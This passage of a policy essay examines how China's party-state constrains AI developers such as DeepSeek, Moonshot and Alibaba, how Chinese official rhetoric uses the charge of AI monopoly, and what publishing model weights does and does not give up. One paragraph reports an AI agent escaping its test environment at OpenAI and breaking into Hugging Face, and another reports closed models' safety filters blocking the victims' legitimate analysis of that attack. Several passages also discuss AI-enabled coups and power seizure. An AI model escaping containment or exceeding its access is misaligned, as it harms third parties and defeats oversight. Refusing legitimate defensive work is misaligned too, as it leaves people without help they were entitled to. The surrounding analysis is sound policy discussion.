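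It is unclear what Ma's offence was. He had insulted the regulators in public, but Ant had also become a huge lender that kept on its own books only about 2% of the loans it arranged, so the regulators had ordinary financial reasons to intervene. A founder could conclude that he should never criticise officials, or that he should never let his company grow large in an area the state considers its own. Only the second conclusion has much to do with developer power.

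The pressure eased once the state needed the companies again. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and China's economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On February 17, 2025, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and assured them of the party's support.

AI founders now also advise the government. Liang joined a policy symposium a month before he met Xi. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, describes how young he looked there among the officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. On January 19, 2026, Premier Li Qiang asked a similar group for comments on the draft of China's next five-year plan. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* reported that the group included Yan Junjie.

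The party-state's favour may not last. The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success has made them more confident, which would suggest tighter control, but the weak economy gives them a reason to hold off.

### Party committees and special shares

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in every workplace with at least three full members, and Chinese company law requires firms to let it operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them, but a committee in a private company has no general right to do so. The private-company committee recruits members, runs study sessions and gives officials a contact inside the firm. Its influence depends a lot on whether senior managers sit on it. It is unclear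 whether a party committee has ever changed an AI developer's decision about a model.

Special management shares, which the press calls golden shares, give the state a more targeted hold. A state fund buys about 1% of a company, often of the subsidiary that holds its licences, and receives rights that an ordinary investor would not get for that stake, such as a board seat. In April 2021 a company part-owned by the CAC's investment fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for its Chinese apps, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a vehicle of the same fund bought 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary. These purchases gave officials a say in businesses that distribute news and video. No such share in DeepSeek is publicly known.

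### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took very little state money in its first funding round and a great deal in its second, a few months later, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

| | First round (closed June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share | 2% | About 27% |
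| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The other state investors in October included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, which put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan each.

DeepSeek has not published these amounts, but company registration records support part of this account. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money. If state investors supplied 27% of that money, they bought a little under 5% of DeepSeek in that round.

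A stake of that size does not let the state investors give Liang orders. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that his own large investment in the first round kept him in control. It is unclear whether any state investor also obtained special rights. Still, shareholders usually learn more about a company than outsiders do, so state investors could find out about models that DeepSeek uses only internally, which model filing does not cover.

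### Chips

The state can influence which chips developers buy, and developers need chips to train their models. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies did not announce such an order.

In the leaked, unconfirmed transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, published in Chinese by Gelonghui, Liang said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, roughly a tenth of what it gave the big internet companies. He considered them equal to only 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, too few to train DeepSeek's next generation of models. His main reason for buying them was to help Huawei improve the software that developers need to use its chips. He said DeepSeek could get by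 because it could also buy some "non-compliant" chips, presumably ones that American export rules bar from China.

DeepSeek needs the government's goodwill because it relies partly on chips it is not supposed to have, and the alternative comes from Huawei, a national champion. This does not show that officials ration DeepSeek's chips. Liang blames Huawei's limited production and high prices. In ChinaTalk's view, Liang would rather not be part of "China, Inc." but sees value in siding with Beijing on technological self-reliance.

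### Takeovers and travel

The clearest recent use of state power over an AI company concerns Manus, which makes an AI agent of the same name. On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was acquiring it for about $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the takeover and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the agency's statement was one line long.

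The agency acted under rules from 2021 that let an interdepartmental office review foreign investment for risks to national security. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under those rules. The rules applied even though, as Chambers points out, the deal took place outside China on paper, with an American company buying a Singaporean one. By August 2026 Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

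Chinese commentators tried to reassure other start-ups. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that AI companies could still expand abroad. But raising money abroad was becoming harder too. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reported that the securities regulator was tightening its treatment of "red chip" listings, in which a company incorporated abroad sells shares in a mainly Chinese business.

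The government has also confirmed new travel limits, though only in general terms. Since September 15, 2026, it can bar citizens from leaving China if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on importing and exporting technology. It can also bar those who act illegally abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such offences vaguely, and that outsiders will only learn from actual cases how broadly officials apply the rules.

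Only unnamed sources have described how this affects AI companies. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Beijing had been restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. According to a summary of the report published elsewhere, some executives' spouses and children now also need permission, even for short trips. If so, a founder who angers officials risks his family's freedom to travel as well as his company.

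The CAC can also still open an investigation, as it did with Didi. The same summary cites a report by the technology site Gizmodo that the CAC was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude.

### Did fear keep the founders quiet?

Chinese founders have good reasons to avoid politics, but those reasons alone don't show that fear explains their silence about their own power. Showing that would take some sign that they wanted to raise the subject and decided it was too dangerous, such as a deleted passage, a warning from an official or a former employee's account, and none has come to light.

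Public remarks by founders and their staff make the explanation less convincing. Yan Junjie spoke against AI monopoly at a state-backed conference, and at another, Chen Deli of DeepSeek forecast mass unemployment, a topic Beijing disliked. Party leaders had also spent two years attacking overly powerful technology companies. A founder who said his own company must not become too powerful would have been agreeing with them, unlike Ma, who had told officials they were wrong.

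The leaked meeting is a better test, because Liang thought he was speaking privately. He talked about non-compliant chips, which could cause DeepSeek serious trouble if word got out, but not about what DeepSeek might be able to do to other people. Fear of speaking on the record cannot explain that omission, though he may have been wary of some of the investors or kept to what they wanted to hear.

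Liang dislikes publicity, and Bloomberg's sources, in an article carried by Fortune (2026), partly blame the leak for his pause in fundraising. But he was reserved long before he became politically important. By January 2025 he had given only two interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves, one in 2023 and one in 2024. His reserve looks more like a general habit than a response to one dangerous subject.

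The travel restrictions began in 2026, so they cannot explain what Liang left out in 2024 or what MiniMax left out of its draft prospectus in 2025. The crackdown of 2020 and 2021 came early enough, but a comparison with the years before it reveals little, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not yet exist. It would be good evidence of fear if Alibaba or Baidu had published something like OpenAI's Charter in 2018 and then withdrawn it, but no such document has surfaced.

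State pressure led at least one founder to speak publicly. In April 2018, regulators shut down Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology saying that the app's content had clashed with core socialist values. He promised to strengthen the party's role in the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The apology does not pass the test for an acknowledgment, because Zhang admitted that ByteDance had used its influence badly but not that it had too much influence, and he judged the harm by the party's values.

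Two arguments for fear as the explanation remain. The first is that an admission of excessive power could be used against the company that made it, and Alibaba's fine shows how much a finding of market dominance can cost. The second is that the subject is difficult to confine to companies. In his essay, Dario Amodei considers who might use AI to seize power and puts the Chinese Communist Party ahead of AI companies. A founder in Hangzhou could safely write the part about companies but could not go on to ask what courts, newspapers or voters could do about a government with the same technology, so he might reasonably avoid the subject altogether.

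Self-censorship of this kind leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence does not rule it out. Fear probably narrows what founders would write about power, but nobody has shown that it is the reason they write nothing.

### "A single cent"

Liang's one remark about government money has attracted more attention than it deserves. An investor asked whether DeepSeek could learn from Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. Liang replied that Bell Labs did not need to make money but DeepSeek does, because it has to survive as a company and, in The Low Down's translation, "the government won't give me a single cent".

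On its own, the remark suggests that DeepSeek owes the state nothing. ChinaTalk warns against taking it literally, because the party could coerce a small laboratory whenever it liked. ChinaTalk suggests that Liang wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money soundly. It also interprets the remark as being about what would happen if DeepSeek failed, but Liang does not mention failure in either the Chinese text or the translation.

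ChinaTalk is probably right about the remark's purpose. Its point about coercion is also true, but Liang was talking about money, and a government can control a company without funding it. His claim about money soon looked out of date, because the national AI fund took part in the round that closed in June and state investors bought far more in October. But these investors were buying shares and will want a return, so Liang can still say that nobody has given him anything. The remark is not evidence that he feels free of the state or that he fears it.

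### Is state control a safeguard?

Some would say that Chinese developers have no reason to worry about their own power, because a company that officials can discipline overnight cannot seize power. Regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to begin. They also reversed a takeover between two foreign companies. They could presumably stop a developer that tried to use its models against the government, and detain its managers if necessary. American officials have also overruled a developer, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but they have far less access to companies from the inside than the party does.

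The party-state's hold over the companies makes a coup by a Chinese AI company much less likely than it would be under a weak government. But officials can only stop what they know about. Ant had published a prospectus and Manus had announced its sale, whereas a developer that built a far stronger model for its own use would not have to announce it. Whether state shareholders or a party committee found out would depend on what managers told them and whether they understood it.

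The state may also become less willing to act against the companies as it comes to depend on them. It ended the last crackdown when it needed growth and feared falling behind the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders have since encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Both the state and the companies would know that shutting down a developer whose models help to run hospitals and power grids would be far more disruptive than shutting down a ride-hailing app.

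On the opposing view, the party-state's control over the companies is itself the problem, because it concentrates control over AI in a government that no independent court, free press or competitive election can check. In the Manus case, for example, the parties could not ask a court to overturn the security review decision, because such decisions are final under China's foreign investment law, and the agency did not explain its reasons. Anthropic could object publicly to the American order on its models, whereas Ma vanished from public life for months after he criticised his regulators.

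A head of state could also attempt the kind of AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes. A leader who firmly controlled every major developer could get the necessary AI more easily than one who had to persuade independent companies to build it. There is no evidence that China's leaders have asked for such AI, but the controls that would stop DeepSeek from taking power would also make it hard for the company to refuse if they did.

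The two sides are therefore arguing about different dangers. State control is a fairly strong safeguard against a Chinese company overpowering the government, as long as officials can see what the company has built. It protects citizens much less, because power is still concentrated, but in the state instead of a company. By the standards of fairness, oversight and openness in Anthropic's constitution, the party-state would do worse than most of the companies it supervises.

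Closing the gap in what officials know would sharpen this conflict. If China required developers to report powerful internal models, a company could no longer build one in secret, and the party-state would learn of each new capability before the public.

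## Whose dominance do Chinese statements about AI monopoly attack?

Chinese officials and state media often warn about monopoly in AI, by which they mean American monopoly, and they present Chinese developers as the remedy. Much of the complaint is true, and it is useful to both the party-state and the companies. But a company can agree with all of it without asking what it could do with its own power.

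### Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang made the best-known official statement on July 26, 2025, when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said a few countries and a few enterprises held the key resources and capabilities. He warned that with monopoly and restrictions, AI would become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

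Li named no country or company, but he left little doubt that he meant American dominance. He complained of limits on exchanges of talent and of a shortage of AI chips, which American export controls keep from Chinese buyers. Days earlier, President Trump had announced that he would cut AI regulation to preserve American dominance, as Sobhan (2025) noted in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*. Taken literally, though, Li's words apply to any small group of powerful companies, which could include Alibaba and Tencent.

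Two English-language reports in Chinese state media, Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), omit the warning about monopoly. Both emphasise China's willingness to share its technology. They are short summaries, so the omission may mean little.

A year later Xi Jinping opened the conference for the first time. In his address, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took as a rebuke to Washington. He also warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries were left behind. The official English text of the address does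 not contain the word "monopoly".

All these remarks are about relations between countries. Li had mentioned enterprises as possible monopolists, but Xi mentioned businesses only as beneficiaries of AI. Xi also wanted AI to remain "always under human control" but did not say which humans should control it, so a company or government that used AI it controlled to dominate everyone else would meet that demand.

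### State media in 2026

Commentators in state media name the target more openly. In June 2026, Lin G. wrote for CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, that "dominant American AI firms" keep their models closed because scarcity lets them charge more. Lin (2026) fears that developing countries will have to pay a few gatekeepers for access to AI, and proposes instead an AI commons, a shared stock of open models that anyone can use and improve.

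Lin asks who captures the dividends of AI and says that technology leaders prefer to avoid the question, but Lin puts it only to the Americans. Lin says, without offering evidence, that Chinese companies' openness to partnership goes beyond "mere commercial calculation". Lin concedes that open source alone will not produce fair outcomes, and asks who should decide which uses of AI are acceptable. The answer Lin proposes is dialogue between countries, which would not necessarily restrain any developer.

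Nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, calling themselves the Little Tech Association, sent a letter asking the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published in August in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, Cui Qi used the letter to argue that closed approaches "tend to entrench monopolies". The English version of the article is more diplomatic than the Chinese original, published two days earlier. In English, Cui blames "certain voices in the U.S." for treating AI as a zero-sum contest, while in Chinese he blames the American side as a whole.

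Cui also makes Chinese models sound more dominant in America than the evidence supports. He writes that they account for more than 30% of weekly usage among US enterprises. Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* gives what appears to be the same figure but limits it to American companies using OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between many models. That figure would leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

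Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, accuses American policymakers of shielding their own AI companies from cheaper competition. It recommends that Washington regulate those companies' closed models instead, so the stricter control it wants would apply only to powerful American developers.

The party's theoretical journal Qiushi has come closest to describing a developer's power, by recognising that a developer can abuse its control over access. On November 4, 2026, a commentator on Qiushi's website accused certain countries of trying to monopolise advanced chips, training data and computing power, and certain companies of abusing their dominant position by putting broad regional limits in their user agreements that shut out competitors. The commentator named no company, but the description fits Anthropic, whose 2025 rule excludes firms whose majority owners are in China.

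The commentator argues that AI belongs to everyone because models learn from the writings of all humanity, depend on decades of research in many countries, and improve through the questions of hundreds of millions of users. This is as true of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao as it is of Claude, so any claim the public has on American models should extend to Chinese ones. The commentator does not say what Alibaba or ByteDance might owe in return.

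A private newspaper, the South China Morning Post, made much the same case in July. Its editorial *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026) praised new models from Moonshot and Alibaba and contrasted them with the restrictive terms of American providers. The editorial disclosed that "Alibaba owns this newspaper" but did not discuss what Alibaba gains from this argument, or that owning a newspaper gives an AI developer another way to influence opinion about AI.

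| Speaker | Who is said to dominate | Who is said to benefit from openness | What is said of the speaker's own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | A few unnamed countries and enterprises | More countries, especially developing ones | China will share its technology |
| Lin, June 2026 | American AI companies | Developing countries | Chinese companies are generous partners |
| Xi, July 2026 | An unnamed single country | Developing countries and all businesses | China provides public goods |
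| South China Morning Post, July 2026 | The United States | Developing countries and Hong Kong | Alibaba owns the newspaper |
| People's Daily, August 2026 | US policymakers and established companies | American start-ups and foreign developers | Chinese models are indispensable |
| Science and Technology Daily, August 2026 | American AI giants | American businesses and consumers | Chinese models are cheap and useful for security |
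| Qiushi's commentator, November 2026 | Unnamed countries and companies | Developing countries and their small technology firms | Chinese models are among the most used |

### How Moonshot launched Kimi K3

Moonshot AI was more modest when it released its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, the day of Xi's address. It introduced K3 as "open frontier intelligence" but conceded in *Kimi K3* that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Moonshot presented itself as a challenger that had nearly caught up with the Americans, and it did not accuse them of monopoly.

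Others gave the release of Kimi K3 its political meaning. The Shanghai news outlet Knews described it as breaking the monopoly of closed AI in the headline *Kimi K3全面开源 打破闭源AI垄断格局* (2026). Beijing's city government presented the model as a local achievement in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

Alibaba staff have spoken of monopoly more directly, as Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team did at Wuzhen in November. It is unclear whether Zhipu or Baidu made similar claims when they launched models in 2026.

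### Why the language suits both the state and the companies

The Chinese government uses the charge of monopoly to answer American restrictions. Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, and in July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton also demanded that companies doing business with the US government be barred from using Chinese open models. Arguing about monopoly lets Beijing side with customers who want cheaper products and more choice, whereas arguing only about security would require it to persuade foreigners to trust it.

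The argument also appeals to the many countries that have no leading AI developer. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, pointed out in the site's forum on Xi's address that policymakers in Washington may dismiss such language but are not its intended audience. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional or international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

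Companies can benefit from the same language without changing their business plans. Moonshot had a commercial reason to let others run K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity and it had stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launch. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the model would let it spread on other organisations' computers and help Moonshot compete with American developers. Officials could praise the same decision as a gift to the world.

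Nobody has shown that officials arranged this. DigiChina called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but a start-up seeking publicity would have chosen that day anyway. Lim and Wen (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* that China's preference for open models fits Xi's message, though not necessarily by design. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, described how companies interpret the careful language of official speeches and may benefit from aligning with it, so no one has to give them an order.

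The change is especially convenient for Alibaba. Chinese regulators punished the company in 2021 for abusing its market dominance, but in the debate about AI the monopolist is foreign, so Alibaba can present itself as an opponent of monopoly. This may help explain why Chinese executives speak so comfortably about monopoly only a few years after the crackdown.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

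Beijing has also backed the appeal with a permanent organisation. Li proposed an international AI body in his 2025 speech, and in July 2026 Xi announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been founded in Shanghai. Qiushi's commentator says representatives of 29 countries signed up to it, and calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI.

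Lim and Wen report that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. They also quote a commentary from the day before Xi's address, in which Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, called for "another order" built on an open-source AI ecosystem. State media describe the American controls as an "AI Iron Curtain".

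WAICO may give smaller countries a greater say in the rules for AI. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University presents it as part of a vision of AI as a global public good. She asks whether AI's benefits will be shared or "concentrated among only a handful of countries". But spreading the benefits across more countries could leave the developers just as powerful. If Kenya and Indonesia both ran their public services on the same Chinese company's model, more countries would be using AI and that company would have more influence.

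Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai recognize part of this problem. They argue that cooperation with developing countries should build local skills, data and computing capacity instead of exporting finished technology, which could create a new technological dependence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing is partly attracted by that dependence. She told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models offers a rare opportunity to make other countries rely on Chinese technology, and that WAICO is one way to encourage this reliance.

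Schaefer also doubts that WAICO will succeed. China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not done particularly well, though she considers this offer more attractive than most. It is unclear whether WAICO will have any authority over companies. None of the practical help that Xi announced alongside it would restrict developers.

### How much of the complaint is true?

Li was right that a few companies hold the scarcest resources. American firms control most of the computing power for building frontier models, and a shortage of computing power has made it hard for Moonshot to serve its customers. Foreign customers also have good reason to worry about depending on American developers. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted that K3 appeared only a month after Anthropic's two best models had suddenly been withdrawn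 on government orders.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also supports the complaint. During an internal test at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, and reconstructed the attack within hours. The incident shows how a developer's decisions about its model's behaviour can prevent even the victim of an attack from getting help, though state media tell the story as an advertisement for Chinese technology.

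American companies have also argued against restrictions. The Little Tech start-ups warned that a ban would protect established companies and act as a "tax on intelligence". Days later Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also wrote to the government, and Nvidia and its co-signers argued that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". These companies have their own interests, since the start-ups want cheap models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them. But they were not repeating Chinese propaganda, and their economic argument is sound. OpenAI cut the price of one model by as much as 80% on July 30, and Science and Technology Daily says many people saw the cut as a response to Chinese competition.

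Some Americans disagree. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who fears that the dominance of open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has as much at stake in this argument as Moonshot does.

### What the complaint leaves out

Chinese critics of AI monopoly mostly object to developers' power to control access and collect excessive profit. They say much less about the power to shape what a model tells its users, and almost nothing about a company's private use of models stronger than those it releases. Cheap, widely available models do least to limit these last two powers. Liang Wenfeng and Yan Junjie also focused on profit and monopoly when they spoke about AI's future.

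State media also judge dominance differently when it is Chinese. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in People's Daily on November 27, Gu Yekai presents the wide use of Chinese models purely as a success. Gu reports that Chinese models had led weekly usage on OpenRouter for 29 weeks in a row and that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, adds that developers around the world are beginning to use Chinese open models as a benchmark.

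The OpenRouter figures do not amount to a monopoly, because they combine many competing Chinese developers and cover only one marketplace. But Li complained about a few countries as well as a few companies. Xiao calls China and the United States the world's two leading AI powers, so by Li's standard China is now one of those few countries.

Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, was unusually candid when he told Knews that the company whose infrastructure the most people use can define the rules. He compared open AI models to Android, the phone operating system that overtook Apple's in market share, and meant this as a reason for China to stay open. But Android's openness did not stop Google from becoming powerful. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for using Android to strengthen its dominance in internet search.

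American leaders also prefer to talk about a rival's power. Trump has said that the United States must stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", and Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. But Amodei went on to name AI companies, including his own, as a concern. A Chinese founder could likewise name Washington as the main concern and then include their own company.

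## Does releasing model weights limit the developer's own power?

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, gives up only part of its power over AI. It loses control over who can use that model. Its ability to profit from the model and to control how it behaves is weakened but not lost, and publication does not affect what the company does with a model beforehand.

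### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's app or API. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that users can also modify the model and keep their data private. The developer can no longer reserve the model for itself or its customers, cut off a particular user, or decide what changes people make. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. If Anthropic had published the weights, other people's copies would have kept running.

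Few people can run the largest models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which even at one byte each would fill 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A small business that wants to use such a model usually has to rent it from a cloud company, which can raise the price or end the contract much as the developer could have. Releasing the weights therefore shifts some of the developer's power over access to users and some to whoever owns the computers. Alibaba keeps part of that power because it is also China's leading cloud provider.

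### What it keeps

Developers of open models rarely publish their training data or all their training code. In the leaked transcript of his investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said that data amounts to almost half of a model and that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling it. He also offered to explain to rivals, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, how to reproduce DeepSeek's results, but they would still need the data, the staff and the chips. Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and that he wanted to buy as many more as he could at a reasonable price.

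Someone who downloads a model therefore gets the finished model but not the means to make the next one. The developer decides whether and when to release that next model. Until then, the company can use it privately, which is what Liang had in mind when he said DeepSeek's models should be useful to DeepSeek first. Open weights do not limit this power, because the developer exercises all of it before release.

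The developer also keeps its own hosted service. Meinhardt and colleagues expect many people to continue using the apps and APIs of DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, which typically gives those companies control of the users' data. Developers also hope that people who like their free models will buy their other products.

Power over a model's behaviour is harder to assess. Users can change how an open model answers, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that investigators removed political censorship from Chinese models fairly easily. But unless someone makes such changes, the model keeps the manner and opinions that its developer trained into it, wherever it runs. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones, so a developer's choices can spread well beyond its own app. This influence is weak, however, because the developer cannot later revise those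 choices in copies it does not run.

### Can anyone undercut DeepSeek with its own model?

Liang told investors that publishing DeepSeek's models does not hurt its income, because outside companies that host them cannot make a profit at DeepSeek's prices. His own figures can be used to check this claim.

DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. Liang would write off Nvidia's chips over five years, and a server that lasts that long brings in six times what it cost. Liang calls this a sixfold profit, but it is revenue. Subtracting the price of the server leaves five times its cost, before electricity, finance, staff and research.

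A rival might offer the same model at the same price but need four times as much equipment as DeepSeek to serve the same customers. It would earn the same amount as DeepSeek on four times the outlay, so it would repay its equipment in 40 months instead of ten. In general, the rival's payback time is ten months multiplied by its equipment cost relative to DeepSeek's.

| Rival's equipment cost compared with DeepSeek's | Months to repay it | Revenue over five years per yuan spent |
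|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 6.00 yuan |
| 2 times | 20 | 3.00 yuan |
| 4 times | 40 | 1.50 yuan |
| 6 times | 60 | 1.00 yuan |
| 8 times | 80 | 0.75 yuan |

Excluding electricity and financing costs, outside hosts lose money only if their costs are more than six times DeepSeek's. Liang says Alibaba's or Tencent's costs are probably "several times" higher, so they could either make or lose money.

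More realistic assumptions make Liang's claim more plausible. If electricity and interest added half the price of the equipment over its life, a rival would break even at four times DeepSeek's costs. If DeepSeek halved its prices after the first year, a server would bring in only 3.6 times its cost over five years. Huawei's chips, which Liang would write off over three years at most, would also bring in 3.6 times their cost if prices stayed constant. He expects DeepSeek's own multiple to fall to four or three eventually. His claim is therefore plausible for an inefficient host, but a good engineering company with twice DeepSeek's costs could still make money.

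Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). This shows that businesses will pay someone other than the developer to run these models, which gives them an alternative if the developer treats them badly. It does not refute Liang, because Fireworks may not be profitable and may charge more than DeepSeek does.

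Liang's argument implies that open weights may only weakly restrain DeepSeek. He concedes that if DeepSeek tried to earn a hundredfold return, a host with 20 times its costs could undercut it. Open weights therefore limit DeepSeek's prices, and the limit depends on the costs of the most efficient outside host. But if no other host comes close to DeepSeek's costs, that limit is well above what DeepSeek charges now, and only the restraint Liang advocates keeps its prices where they are.

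He himself told investors that doubling current prices would hardly reduce usage and would nearly double revenue. He also described launching one model at a high price for fear of too much demand, then cutting the price to a quarter of that, to cheers from his staff. If he is right about demand, DeepSeek has considerable power over its customers and has chosen not to use it.

### What the companies release and what they hold back

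DeepSeek says it runs the same models that it publishes. Liang was less definite about the future. He told investors that DeepSeek's strongest models "may" also be open, because he saw no necessary benefit in closing them, and he asked what good a closed model had done ByteDance.

Alibaba sometimes sells access before it releases a model's weights. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, for the state-run Global Times, that on August 3, 2026, Alibaba began selling API access to Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week. A week of exclusivity gives Alibaba little advantage, although its own staff presumably had the model for longer. MiniMax released its H3 video model and its weights on the same day.

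Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily called it the largest open model in the world. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Both are flagship models, so Chinese developers are not only releasing old or inferior ones.

But few of the larger developers release the weights of all their models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each have some open models and some closed ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report also describes ByteDance's Doubao as one of the most widely used AI models in China. If Liang is right that ByteDance keeps its main model closed, the company cannot answer questions about its power by saying it gives away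 its best work.

The licences for the weights have become more generous. Alibaba restricted two versions of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, while DeepSeek released R1 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people use, change and redistribute a model commercially. Moonshot kept a little more control over Kimi K2 by requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. A developer can choose different terms for its next model, so these licences limit its power only over models it has already released.

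Meinhardt and colleagues describe Baidu's chief executive as one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. They attribute the change partly to the success of freely licensed models, which had put competitive pressure on other developers to follow.

Baidu's reversal suggests that a company can adopt open weights without having any view on the dangers of its own power. Baidu opened Ernie when keeping it closed had become a disadvantage, and could close later models if the market changed again. Liang told investors that another developer, whose name is redacted in the transcript, also seemed to publish its models reluctantly, whereas DeepSeek did so out of conviction. Users get the same rights either way, but a developer that publishes out of conviction is more likely to open its next model.

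### Who depends on Chinese models?

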